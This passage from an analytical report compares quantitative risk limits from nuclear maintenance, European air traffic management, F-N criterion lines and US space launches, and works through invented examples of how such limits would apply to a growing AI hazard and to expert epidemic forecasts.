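A reactor's hazard can change within hours. Engineers estimate it with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that lists the combinations of equipment failures and operator errors that could cause an accident and estimates how often each would occur. The main result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of times per year that the reactor's fuel would be seriously damaged. This is usually given as a yearly average, which accounts for the share of time each piece of equipment is typically out of service.

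When a pump is out of service, setting its chance of being unavailable to 100% in the model gives the core damage frequency for the plant in its current state. The figure is still a rate per year, even if the plant is in that state only briefly, just as a car can travel at 100 kilometres per hour for ten seconds. A risk monitor is software that recalculates this rate as equipment goes out of service and returns. Plants began using risk monitors in 1988 and had more than 110 in operation by the end of 2003, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers* (2005).

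A yearly average can hide short periods of very high risk. Suppose a reactor normally has a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, and the rate rises to 1 in 500 a year for four hours while two backup systems are out of service. During those hours, core damage is 200 times as likely as usual. But the yearly average rises by only 9%, because four hours is such a small part of a year.

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) became concerned about such peaks in the 1990s. To keep plants running, operators were doing more maintenance without shutting the reactor down, often with several systems out of service at once. Callan (1997), in *Potential Revision to 10 CFR 50.65(a)(3) of the Maintenance Rule*, warned the commissioners that this could cause brief "spikes" in risk even at plants that complied with every regulation. The rule at the time said only that operators "should"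 take account of all the equipment out of service, so inspectors couldn't enforce that provision.

Every plant the NRC had inspected had a programme for assessing the risk of maintenance, but many worked badly. Only five of 21 sites had no weaknesses, and five others had failed to assess at least one combination of repairs before starting work. In some cases, staff had added jobs after the analysts had checked the schedule. At one site, the prepared table of combinations left out some equipment, and the true risk was significantly higher than the table indicated. At the five sites without weaknesses, risk analysts tended to take part in planning and to be in daily contact with the people running the plant. In 1999 the NRC changed the rule to require an assessment before maintenance.

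### A ceiling on the rate and a limit on the total

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015), usually known as NUMARC 93-01, combines two numerical tests for meeting this requirement. The first is a ceiling on the momentary core damage frequency. Operators should think carefully before voluntarily entering any condition in which this frequency exceeds 1 in 1,000 a year (10⁻³). If they do enter one, they should stay only very briefly and understand in detail which events cause the risk.

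The second test limits the probability that accumulates during the work:

added probability = (rate during the work − normal rate) × duration in years

If the result is below one in a million (10⁻⁶), normal work controls are enough. Between one in a million and one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵), operators should take extra precautions and consider factors the model leaves out. Above one in 100,000, they should not normally enter the condition voluntarily. The limits are ten times stricter for accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early.

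The next table applies both tests to a reactor with a normal rate of 10⁻⁵ a year.

| Rate during the work, per year | Duration | Added probability | Rate test | Probability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 days | 0.5 in a million | Below the ceiling | Normal controls |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 days | 4 in a million | Below the ceiling | Additional precautions |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 21 days | 17 in a million | Below the ceiling | Normally avoid |
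| 2 × 10⁻³ | 4 hours | 0.9 in a million | Above the ceiling | Normal controls |

The four-hour job adds so little probability that the second test requires only normal controls, but its rate is twice the ceiling. The three-week job's rate stays well below the ceiling, but the job lasts so long that the probability it adds calls for more than normal controls.

A high peak is a concern even when it adds less than one in a million to the probability of an accident, because that figure assumes the job finishes on time. If a seized bolt stretches the four hours to two days, the added probability rises to 11 in a million, above the highest limit. A high rate leaves little time to recover from such a delay. Many of the precautions that the Nuclear Energy Institute recommends therefore shorten the work, such as having the parts ready beforehand, letting the crew practise on a mock-up, and working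 around the clock. Others lower the rate itself, for example by keeping people away from equipment that could trigger an accident.

Even together, the two tests don't limit the risk for a whole year, because the second applies to each piece of work separately. Fifty jobs like the one in the first row would each pass both tests, but together they would add 25 in a million to the plant's risk for the year, raising it to 3.5 times its normal level. The same problem arises when AI companies judge each new model by how little risk it adds. The institute advises plants to check the combined effect on their average risk if they often reach the level for additional precautions, and other parts of the maintenance rule limit how poorly important equipment can perform.

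The guideline does avoid one problem of marginal risk assessment by measuring the added risk from a fixed normal state. If one backup pump is already out of service and an operator wants to remove a second, the calculation covers the loss of both. Because each pump protects against the other's failure, losing both could raise the risk a hundredfold even though losing either one alone may hardly change it.

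Although the nuclear industry has detailed models, some of the guidance needs no probabilities. For equipment that protects against fires, operators can use a table that combines the length of the work with the number of ways left to prevent core damage. If at least one way remains, they need additional precautions only after 30 days. If none remains, they need these precautions after three days and should avoid letting the work run beyond 30. Plants also usually rely on judgement about key safety functions when the reactor is shut down.

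The tests are guidance, and the institute describes them as one acceptable approach. NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) endorses the guideline with clarifications. The regulations around it may change because the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor rules in September 2026. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the changes would apply to both existing and new plants and would make more use of risk estimates.

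Paired limits would be useful for AI because a ceiling alone does little to limit the total risk, as Gan's scenario showed. But the reactor limits work partly because the danger ends when the crew puts the equipment back into service. If an AI hazard rises with each new model and never returns to its earlier level, the period for the second limit has no obvious end, so somebody has to choose one, as a flood engineer chooses a design life.

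A risk monitor also depends on knowledge that nobody has about AI. Engineers know which pumps, valves and power supplies a reactor contains and how they connect, and they have failure rates from many years of operation. Core damage is too rare for them to check the final figure directly, but they can check many of the failure rates behind it. SaferAI's ransomware models have a similar structure, but experts or a language model had to guess how AI changes each step. A monitor built on those guesses could show that risk rises when a company removes a safeguard, but its reading would be too uncertain to compare with a limit as precise as one in a million.

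### Air traffic limits that allow for growth

In air traffic, the problem was growing exposure. EUROCONTROL, the organisation through which European states coordinate air navigation, set a limit in its 2001 regulatory requirement ESARR 4, *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM*. The limit is 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour to which air traffic management directly contributes, or about one every 65 million flight hours. The equivalent per flight is 2.31 × 10⁻⁸, which implies an average flight of about an hour and a half.

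Air traffic management covers controllers, their procedures and their equipment, including the parts on board aircraft. It contributes directly to an accident if the accident would not have happened without some failure or event in that system, so a crash caused only by a broken engine doesn't count. The limit applies to commercial aircraft. It covers the system as a whole, so engineers who want to change one part, such as a radar, have to work out that part's share of the limit.

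EUROCONTROL's *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* (2004) explains the derivation, which countries could repeat with their own figures:

allowed rate = (accidents per year × share due to air traffic management) / flight hours in the target year

The accident figures came from 1988 to 1999, and EUROCONTROL put the share due directly to air traffic management at 2%. Crucially, it divided by the flight hours forecast for 2015 instead of those already flown. European aviation strategy at the time aimed to keep the yearly number of such accidents from rising as traffic grew, so the accident rate per flight hour had to fall.

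In an invented example, a region has 15 accidents a year, and two per cent of them is 0.3. Aircraft there fly 10 million hours a year, so the present rate is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If forecasters expect 20 million hours in the target year, the allowed rate must halve to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour to keep the yearly number at 0.3.

Halving the rate can require more than halving the collision risk for each pair of aircraft. If twice as many aircraft share the same airspace, about four times as many pairs could collide. With no other change, collisions per flight hour would double while the limit halves, so the risk for each pair would have to fall to about a quarter of its original level.

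The limit's accuracy depends on the traffic forecast. For countries without their own forecast, EUROCONTROL offered three growth rates. The table applies each rate from 2003 to 2015.

| Yearly traffic growth | Traffic after 12 years | Required fall in accidents per hour | Years for traffic to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.34 times | 26% | 28 |
| 3.6% | 1.53 times | 35% | 20 |
| 4.7% | 1.74 times | 42% | 15 |

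EUROCONTROL advised countries to use the highest growth rate unless they could justify another. This is cautious because overestimating traffic makes the limit stricter than necessary. A country that planned for 2.5% growth and got 4.7% would have 29% more accidents in 2015 than it intended, even if it met its limit exactly.

The limit also effectively expires, because the number of accidents it permits rises with traffic. If traffic grows by 3.6% a year after 2015 and the allowed rate stays the same, that number will be 42% higher by 2025. EUROCONTROL recommended regular reviews, mainly so that countries would use the latest data. European law later incorporated ESARR 4 through a regulation that has since been replaced.

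The calculation takes past performance as the standard, so a country with a poor record would get a lenient limit. EUROCONTROL therefore required any country whose own calculation gave a rate above the European figure of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ to use that figure instead. A country with a better record could keep its own stricter limit or adopt the European one. But some governments understood the strategy to mean that accidents must not increase in their own country either, so they could not adopt the looser European limit. The same total can thus be divided so that risk rises in one place and falls in another.

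Many countries had too few accidents to make the calculation. If a country recorded none, the formula gave an allowed rate of zero, which no system can guarantee. EUROCONTROL suggested searching international databases for more cases or adopting the European rate. If a country had accidents but could not trace any to air traffic management, it could use the European share of 2% or ask a group of experts to choose another.

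The main obstacle to using the method for AI catastrophes is that nobody has a record of past catastrophes with a yearly number that society has decided to tolerate, and no other region has one to borrow. A regulator would first have to choose an acceptable yearly number by other means, as HSE did when it based the British criterion line on a judgement about the installations at Canvey Island. The method might work better for common harms such as fraud, which police and banks already count, though they would still have to decide which cases AI had contributed to.

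That decision is hard even in aviation. EUROCONTROL acknowledged in a later draft, *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, that it is "surprisingly difficult" to define a direct air traffic cause without ambiguity. The draft derives a limit differently, starting from 129 fatal accidents to large Western-built jets between 1990 and 2002 and keeping the 65 that air traffic management could significantly influence. Of these, 34 were flights into the ground or water under the crew's control, 20 were landing accidents, seven were involvements in runway collisions, three were involvements in mid-air collisions, and one was due to turbulence behind another aircraft.

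The draft method then adjusts for falling accident rates, estimates the risk in 2004, and projects it to 2015 so that the number of accidents would not rise with traffic. For types of accident that had not happened in the period, such as a fatal collision between taxiing aircraft, it relies on other evidence, including less serious incidents that could have led to such an accident. The result is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, about 1.6 times the ESARR 4 limit, which was calculated from different data. The two figures are far closer to each other than the forecasts in the AI epidemic surveys were.

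ESARR 4 has five severity classes, from accidents down to events with no immediate effect on safety, but sets a European limit only for accidents. EUROCONTROL deferred limits for the other classes until countries had collected enough consistent data on incidents. Since an accident can be anything from one serious injury to a collision that kills hundreds, the limit does not distinguish between small and large accidents as an F-N curve does.

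The speed of growth is a further difficulty for AI. Under the middle forecast, air traffic would grow by 3.6% a year, so air traffic management had to reduce accidents per flight hour by about 3.5% a year to keep the yearly number of accidents from rising. British railways reduced accidents per train-kilometre more than twice as fast, by 7.4% a year over half a century. If the use of AI for some risky purpose doubles every year, the danger per use has to halve every year to keep the yearly number of accidents the same. After five years, each use would have to be 32 times safer than at the start.

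## Comparing a changing curve with a fixed limit

A regulator who compares a growing AI hazard with an industrial limit has to choose which moment to judge, how long a period to cover and whose risk to count. An example with invented numbers, none of them estimates for AI, shows how much each choice matters.

The limit is the British line, 0.01/N a year, which extends HSE's point for 50 deaths with a slope of −1. The AI curve is 0.002/N a year today and doubles with each model generation. Developers release one generation a year, and the frequency rises smoothly between releases.

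| Years from now | Frequency of events with 50 or more deaths | Multiple of the British limit | Multiple of the Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 25,000 a year | 0.2 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 in 12,500 | 0.4 | 200 |
| 2 | 1 in 6,250 | 0.8 | 400 |
| 2.3 | 1 in 5,000 | 1.0 | 500 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,125 | 1.6 | 800 |
| 5 | 1 in 781 | 6.4 | 3,200 |

Today's curve passes the British test because it is one-fifth as high as the limit. It crosses the limit after 2.3 generations and is 6.4 times as high after five years. These multiples hold at every death toll because the curve and the limit have the same slope. A regulator who judged each generation on release would approve the second, at 0.8 times the limit, and refuse the third, at 1.6 times.

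If developers release two generations a year, the third generation is still the first to fail, but the curve crosses the limit after 1.2 years instead of 2.3. A review planned for two years from now, which would be in time at the slower pace, would then come too late.

People who disagree about the limit may still roughly agree about when the curve will cross it. Doubling the limit delays the crossing by one generation, and a tenfold increase delays it by 3.3 generations. Errors in the curve shift the crossing by the same amounts. If the true frequency is ten times the estimate, the crossing comes 3.3 generations earlier, which in this example means it would already have happened.

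Even when a risk is below the British limit, HSE may tolerate it only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE's withdrawn guidance for inspectors put the bottom of the region where this duty applies a hundred times below the limit, or 0.0001/N here. Today's AI curve is twenty times higher than that, so AI developers would already have to show that they had taken every reasonable precaution. A chemical plant can stay in this region for its whole working life, but a hazard that doubles each generation passes through it in 6.6 generations.

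### Peak, average and total

The AI curve averages 1.8 times the British limit over five years. For a period of T years, the average multiple is

0.2 × (2^T − 1) / (T × ln 2)

The result depends heavily on T. Over three years the average is 0.67 times the limit, which passes, even though the curve ends the third year at 1.6 times the limit. The average since the start reaches the limit only after 3.8 years, when the curve has been above the limit for a year and a half and is almost three times the limit.

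The five-year average also depends on the shape of the growth. If the frequency jumps at each release and stays constant until the next one, the average is 1.2 times the limit instead of 1.8.

A regulator could instead limit the cumulative hazard over five years. Five years at exactly the British limit would give a total of 0.001 for events with 50 or more deaths. The AI curve reaches that total after 4.2 years, when its yearly hazard is 3.7 times the British limit. Developers would then have to stop using the systems for the last ten months.

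A limit on total risk makes sense for a flood wall, which is hard to rebuild halfway through its life. It is harder to defend for AI because it lets developers use several safe years to justify a dangerous one. HSE is stricter about ordinary safeguards and generally expects them to be in place at all times, so a machine needs its guard even if someone runs it only briefly.

Unlike the risk during reactor maintenance, the hazard in this example does not come back down. Each period starts at the level where the previous one ended, so the final value is the most useful of the three figures. In Gan's scenario, too, the average hazard was only modestly above the ceiling, while the final hazard was far above it.

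### A limit the curve already exceeds

Today's AI curve already exceeds the Dutch line of 10⁻³/N² a year. It is 2N times the line, so it is 20 times too high at 10 deaths and 2,000 times too high at 1,000. Five generations later, it is 640 and 64,000 times too high.

Indexing the curve by capability or date therefore changes only the margin by which the risk exceeds the limit. If the curve had doubled at the same pace in the past, it would have met the Dutch limit at 10 deaths about four generations ago, and at 1,000 deaths eleven generations ago. A regulator who only has to decide whether the risk exceeds the limit doesn't need a forecast. The margin does matter to people designing safeguards, because protection that is sufficient today would be 32 times too weak after five generations.

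### Whose risk to count

Suppose four developers each have a curve of 0.004/N. Each is at 0.4 times the British limit, so each passes on its own. If the regulator judges them together, they fail, because their combined curve is 0.016/N, or 1.6 times the limit. Judging four equal developers together brings the crossing forward by two generations, because four is two doublings.

HSE's limit applies to any activity whose risk is assessed as a whole. HSE's examples include all the chemical units one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, and a railway line that carries dangerous goods. An AI company has no obvious equivalent, because its models may run in many data centres and the people they harm may live anywhere.

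Regulators judge chemical sites one at a time because a plant's neighbours are mostly exposed to that plant, so a limit on each site also limits the risk to each neighbourhood. This reasoning also applies poorly to AI, because everyone is exposed to every AI developer at once. An attacker can choose the most useful model available, so for misuse it makes most sense to judge all the available models together. A limit for each developer is more reasonable for accidents inside one company, provided the regulator also tracks the total risk across developers.

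*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. It also converts the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours into one per 114,155 years of flying by a single aircraft. If 10,000 aircraft were in the air at all times, the same rate would mean a catastrophe about every eleven years.

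However, a limit meant for one site would be too strict for the whole industry. TU Delft's formula for dividing a national limit among sites gives the official Dutch constant of 10⁻³ when there are 1,000 sites. If all AI in the country is treated as one activity, with the same allowances for voluntariness and aversion to large accidents, the constant rises to 1 and the limit becomes 1/N², a thousand times higher than the limit for one site.

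The invented curve for today's AI is below this national line for events with up to 500 deaths and above it for larger ones. After five generations, it is above the line for events with 16 or more deaths. So with a national limit, indexing does affect where the curve exceeds the limit, even under the Dutch approach. However, the formula covers only one country, and nobody has agreed how to divide up a worldwide limit.

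### Limits per launch

US rules for space launches limit risk per launch instead of per year. Under *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the online federal regulations (eCFR), an operator may launch a rocket only if the expected number of casualties (deaths and serious injuries) among the general public is at most 0.0001. For an orbital launch, this limit covers the period from liftoff until the rocket reaches orbit. The launch also may not expose any member of the public to more than a one in a million chance of becoming a casualty.

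These limits don't restrict how often rockets fly. Ten launches a year at the limit would give 0.001 expected casualties a year, and a thousand would give 0.1. IAASS, an international association for space safety, recommended the same limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission, aiming for a yearly risk to people on the ground three times lower than that from conventional aviation, based on conditions at the time. Like the European air traffic limit, such a figure gradually becomes too lenient as the number of flights grows.

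A similar limit on AI releases would let developers release more dangerous models by replacing them sooner. Suppose each release may use up as much risk as the British line allows in one year, developers retire each generation when the next one arrives, and the frequency stays constant between releases. With one release a year, the third generation uses 1.6 times its allowance and fails. With two releases a year, each generation is in use for only six months, so the third uses 0.8 times its allowance and passes, although the yearly frequency while it is in use is still 1.6 times the British limit.

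Developers could also divide one large upgrade into several small releases, each with its own allowance. A regulator could prevent this by capping each developer's yearly total, but the limit would then no longer be per release.

An AI release resembles a rocket launch in some ways. A company chooses the date, assesses the risk beforehand and can still call it off. But the danger from a rocket to people on the ground mostly ends within minutes, whereas people can misuse an AI model for years after its release. The comparison works better for step hazard, although the relevant event may be the training of a model or its first use inside the company, before any release.

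The launch rules also require operators to resolve any conflict between flight data and the safety analysis before that vehicle flies again. AI companies can apply this rule to faults that appear quickly, but not easily to misuse that takes a year to plan, because they may have released two more models by then.

Another part of the launch rules may suit AI better than the limit itself. Operators must protect the public against high-consequence events, and one way to comply is to show that any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties. This calculation assumes that the failure has already happened, so a low estimate of its probability doesn't reduce the result. An AI company could assume that someone has bypassed its safeguards or stolen the model, and then estimate the harm. Rocket operators can also comply by being able to abort the flight, but an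 AI company has no equivalent option for a model people have already downloaded.

### The epidemic estimates against the lines

Applying the same lines to real forecasts requires extending them a long way. At 100,000 deaths, the extended British line allows a frequency of 10⁻⁷ a year and the Dutch line 10⁻¹³. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the risk of an epidemic of that size at 0.3% for 2028, or 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists.

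| Yearly risk of at least 100,000 deaths | Multiple of the British line | Multiple of the Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3%, baseline | 30,000 | 30 billion |
| 1.5%, if AI matches the best virologists | 150,000 | 150 billion |
| 1.2 percentage points, the difference | 120,000 | 120 billion |

The 0.3% covers every epidemic that people might cause, including by accident or without any AI, so it doesn't isolate the risk from AI. The last row is closer to what a regulator of AI would want to judge.

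Regulators designed both lines for single sites and much smaller accidents. The calculation extends HSE's point to a death toll 2,000 times as large. For comparison, the Bhopal gas leak of 1984 killed an estimated 3,000 people, according to TU Delft. No accepted standard exists for events of this size, so the multiples don't show that AI companies are breaking one.

A more generous comparison would give AI the combined allowance of a thousand British sites, 10⁻⁴ (0.01%) a year. The difference of 1.2 percentage points is still 120 times that. But the conclusion depends on the forecaster. A quarter of the people in the follow-up survey put the total risk at 0.005% or less, and 0.005% is half this allowance. Parry and colleagues found that forecasts fell within a notably narrower range once respondents had seen the laboratory results and each other's answers. That convergence is useful, but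 respondents can agree after reading each other's forecasts and still be wrong.

Indexing by capability makes little difference to this comparison. It separates 0.3% from 1.5%, a fivefold difference, but both figures are far above the two single-site lines. Indexing would matter more if a regulator set a limit between those figures, such as 0.5% a year.

### Inconsistent results

The rule that a curve must stay below the line everywhere has a flaw that would exist even if hazards never changed. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that it can give unreasonable and inconsistent judgments. The test depends only on the point where the curve is highest relative to the line:

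v = the largest value of F(N) / C(N) over all N

Here C(N) is the limit at N deaths. A system is tolerable if v is 1 or less. No other feature of the curve, including the expected number of deaths, affects the result.

That average is the sum of the curve's heights at N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. An accident that kills 20 people adds its frequency to the first 20 heights, so the sum counts every death once. A system whose curve follows the line 0.01/N up to 1,000 deaths has 0.075 expected deaths a year. A system whose only possible accident kills 1,000 people once in 100,000 years has 0.01 expected deaths a year. Both just pass, although the first is expected to kill 7.5 times as many people. Høj reports the same factor and concludes that criterion lines cannot be recommended for evaluating risk.

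Evans and Verlander considered inconsistency the more serious problem. If two systems are each exactly at the limit, the two together should be at their combined limit. Evans and Høj give a counterexample with a limit line of 1/N. The first system has accidents that kill 10 people 0.1 times a year, and the second has accidents that kill 100 people 0.01 times a year. Each has v = 1. The combined limit is 2/N, or 0.2 a year at 10 deaths, but accidents with 10 or more deaths happen only 0.11 times a year across both systems. The pair therefore has v = 0.55 and appears to be well within the limit.

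The same method can make two failing systems pass. If both accidents become 50% more frequent, each system has v = 1.5, but together they have v = 0.825. A company with two failing plants could therefore pass by having them assessed together, without making either safer. In the example of the four developers, the result changed because four limits became one. Here the result changes even though the regulator adds the limits together.

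Indexing does not fix this, and it can create new inconsistencies. Suppose the limit is the British line and the next generation of AI is equally likely to be either of two kinds. The first would cause 10-death accidents at a frequency of 0.0015 a year, and the second 100-death accidents at 0.00015 a year.

| | Multiple of the limit at 10 deaths | Multiple of the limit at 100 deaths | Result | Expected deaths a year |
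|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 1.5 | 0 | Fails | 0.015 |
| Second kind | 0.15 | 1.5 | Fails | 0.015 |
| Average for next year | 0.825 | 0.75 | Passes | 0.015 |

The dated curve passes even though both systems it might describe would fail. A regulator who approved the next generation because of this result would certainly regret it on learning which kind had arrived. Averaging over time can cause the same problem if small accidents dominate in one year and large ones in the next.

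Averaging risk curves across capability levels can hide a failure at every level only if the curves have different shapes. In the main invented example, every generation's curve has the same shape, so this can't happen. The curve in Righetti's epidemic model also mostly keeps its shape as AI improves. But if more capable AI mainly adds very large disasters, the shape changes, and a regulator who uses a criterion line should test each capability level separately before averaging.

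Evans and Verlander propose minimising expected disutility, or average harm, instead. Regulators can give extra weight to large accidents if they think the public does. Averages add up consistently however the systems are divided, and all three rows of the table have the same expected deaths. HSE moved in this direction in guidance it has since withdrawn, telling inspectors to prefer expected deaths because research had questioned mathematical formulas for aversion to large accidents. The guidance converted the British limit into a value of 75,000, apparently in deaths per million years, which matches the 0.075 a year above.

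Expected harm also makes it easier to compare a safeguard's benefits with its cost. Righetti equates the increase in epidemic risk from the modelled AI capabilities with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. A measure that reliably halved the increase would be worth about $50 billion a year.

For the worst AI risks, however, expected harm can depend almost entirely on the least reliable estimate. A one in a million yearly chance of killing eight billion people adds 8,000 expected deaths a year, while a chance of one in ten million adds 800. No available evidence could distinguish these two probabilities. A curve keeps the estimate for extinction separate from the better-supported estimates for smaller disasters. Expected harm is the better basis for adding and comparing risks, but a regulator would still need the curve to see which events the total comes from.

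### Forecast dates that keep moving

Dating the crossing requires a forecast of when each capability level will arrive. The AI Futures Project, which proposed the monthly risk cap, publishes regular forecasts and explains each change, so its record shows how unstable such dates can be.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave earlier dates than before for the arrival of an automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident".

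The forecasts changed again less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's findings on Anthropic to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

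The group's comparison with its own scenario, *AI 2027*, also changed quickly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a July update raised this to about 75%. By November, the group estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The November estimate measures something different from the earlier two, so it doesn't show that the same progress went from behind the scenario to ahead of it. But anyone who had used the February figure to date a risk curve would have had good reason to revise the dates twice within the year.

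Such revisions have a large effect on a dated curve. If the hazard doubles every year, bringing a capability level forward by a year and a half multiplies the frequency forecast for a given date by about 2.8. At the same rate, the two-year gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's April dates changes the forecast by a factor of four. Even within the November update, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher ranges from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. These differences in timing don't change which generation would first fail the British test in the invented example.

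Dates are still useful. The group changed its forecasts because it had new evidence, and a forecaster who never did so would be less reliable. A regulator also needs an approximate date to know when to hire inspectors or when safeguards must be ready. If safeguards take two years to prepare, a forecast of one to three years is precise enough to show that work should start now.

The November dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. An effective limit would break this assumption. If a regulator forecasts that the curve will cross the limit in 2.3 years and then stops developers from releasing the third generation, the curve never crosses it, and critics may call the forecast a false alarm. Forecasters can avoid this by publishing two dated curves, one with the limit enforced and one without it.
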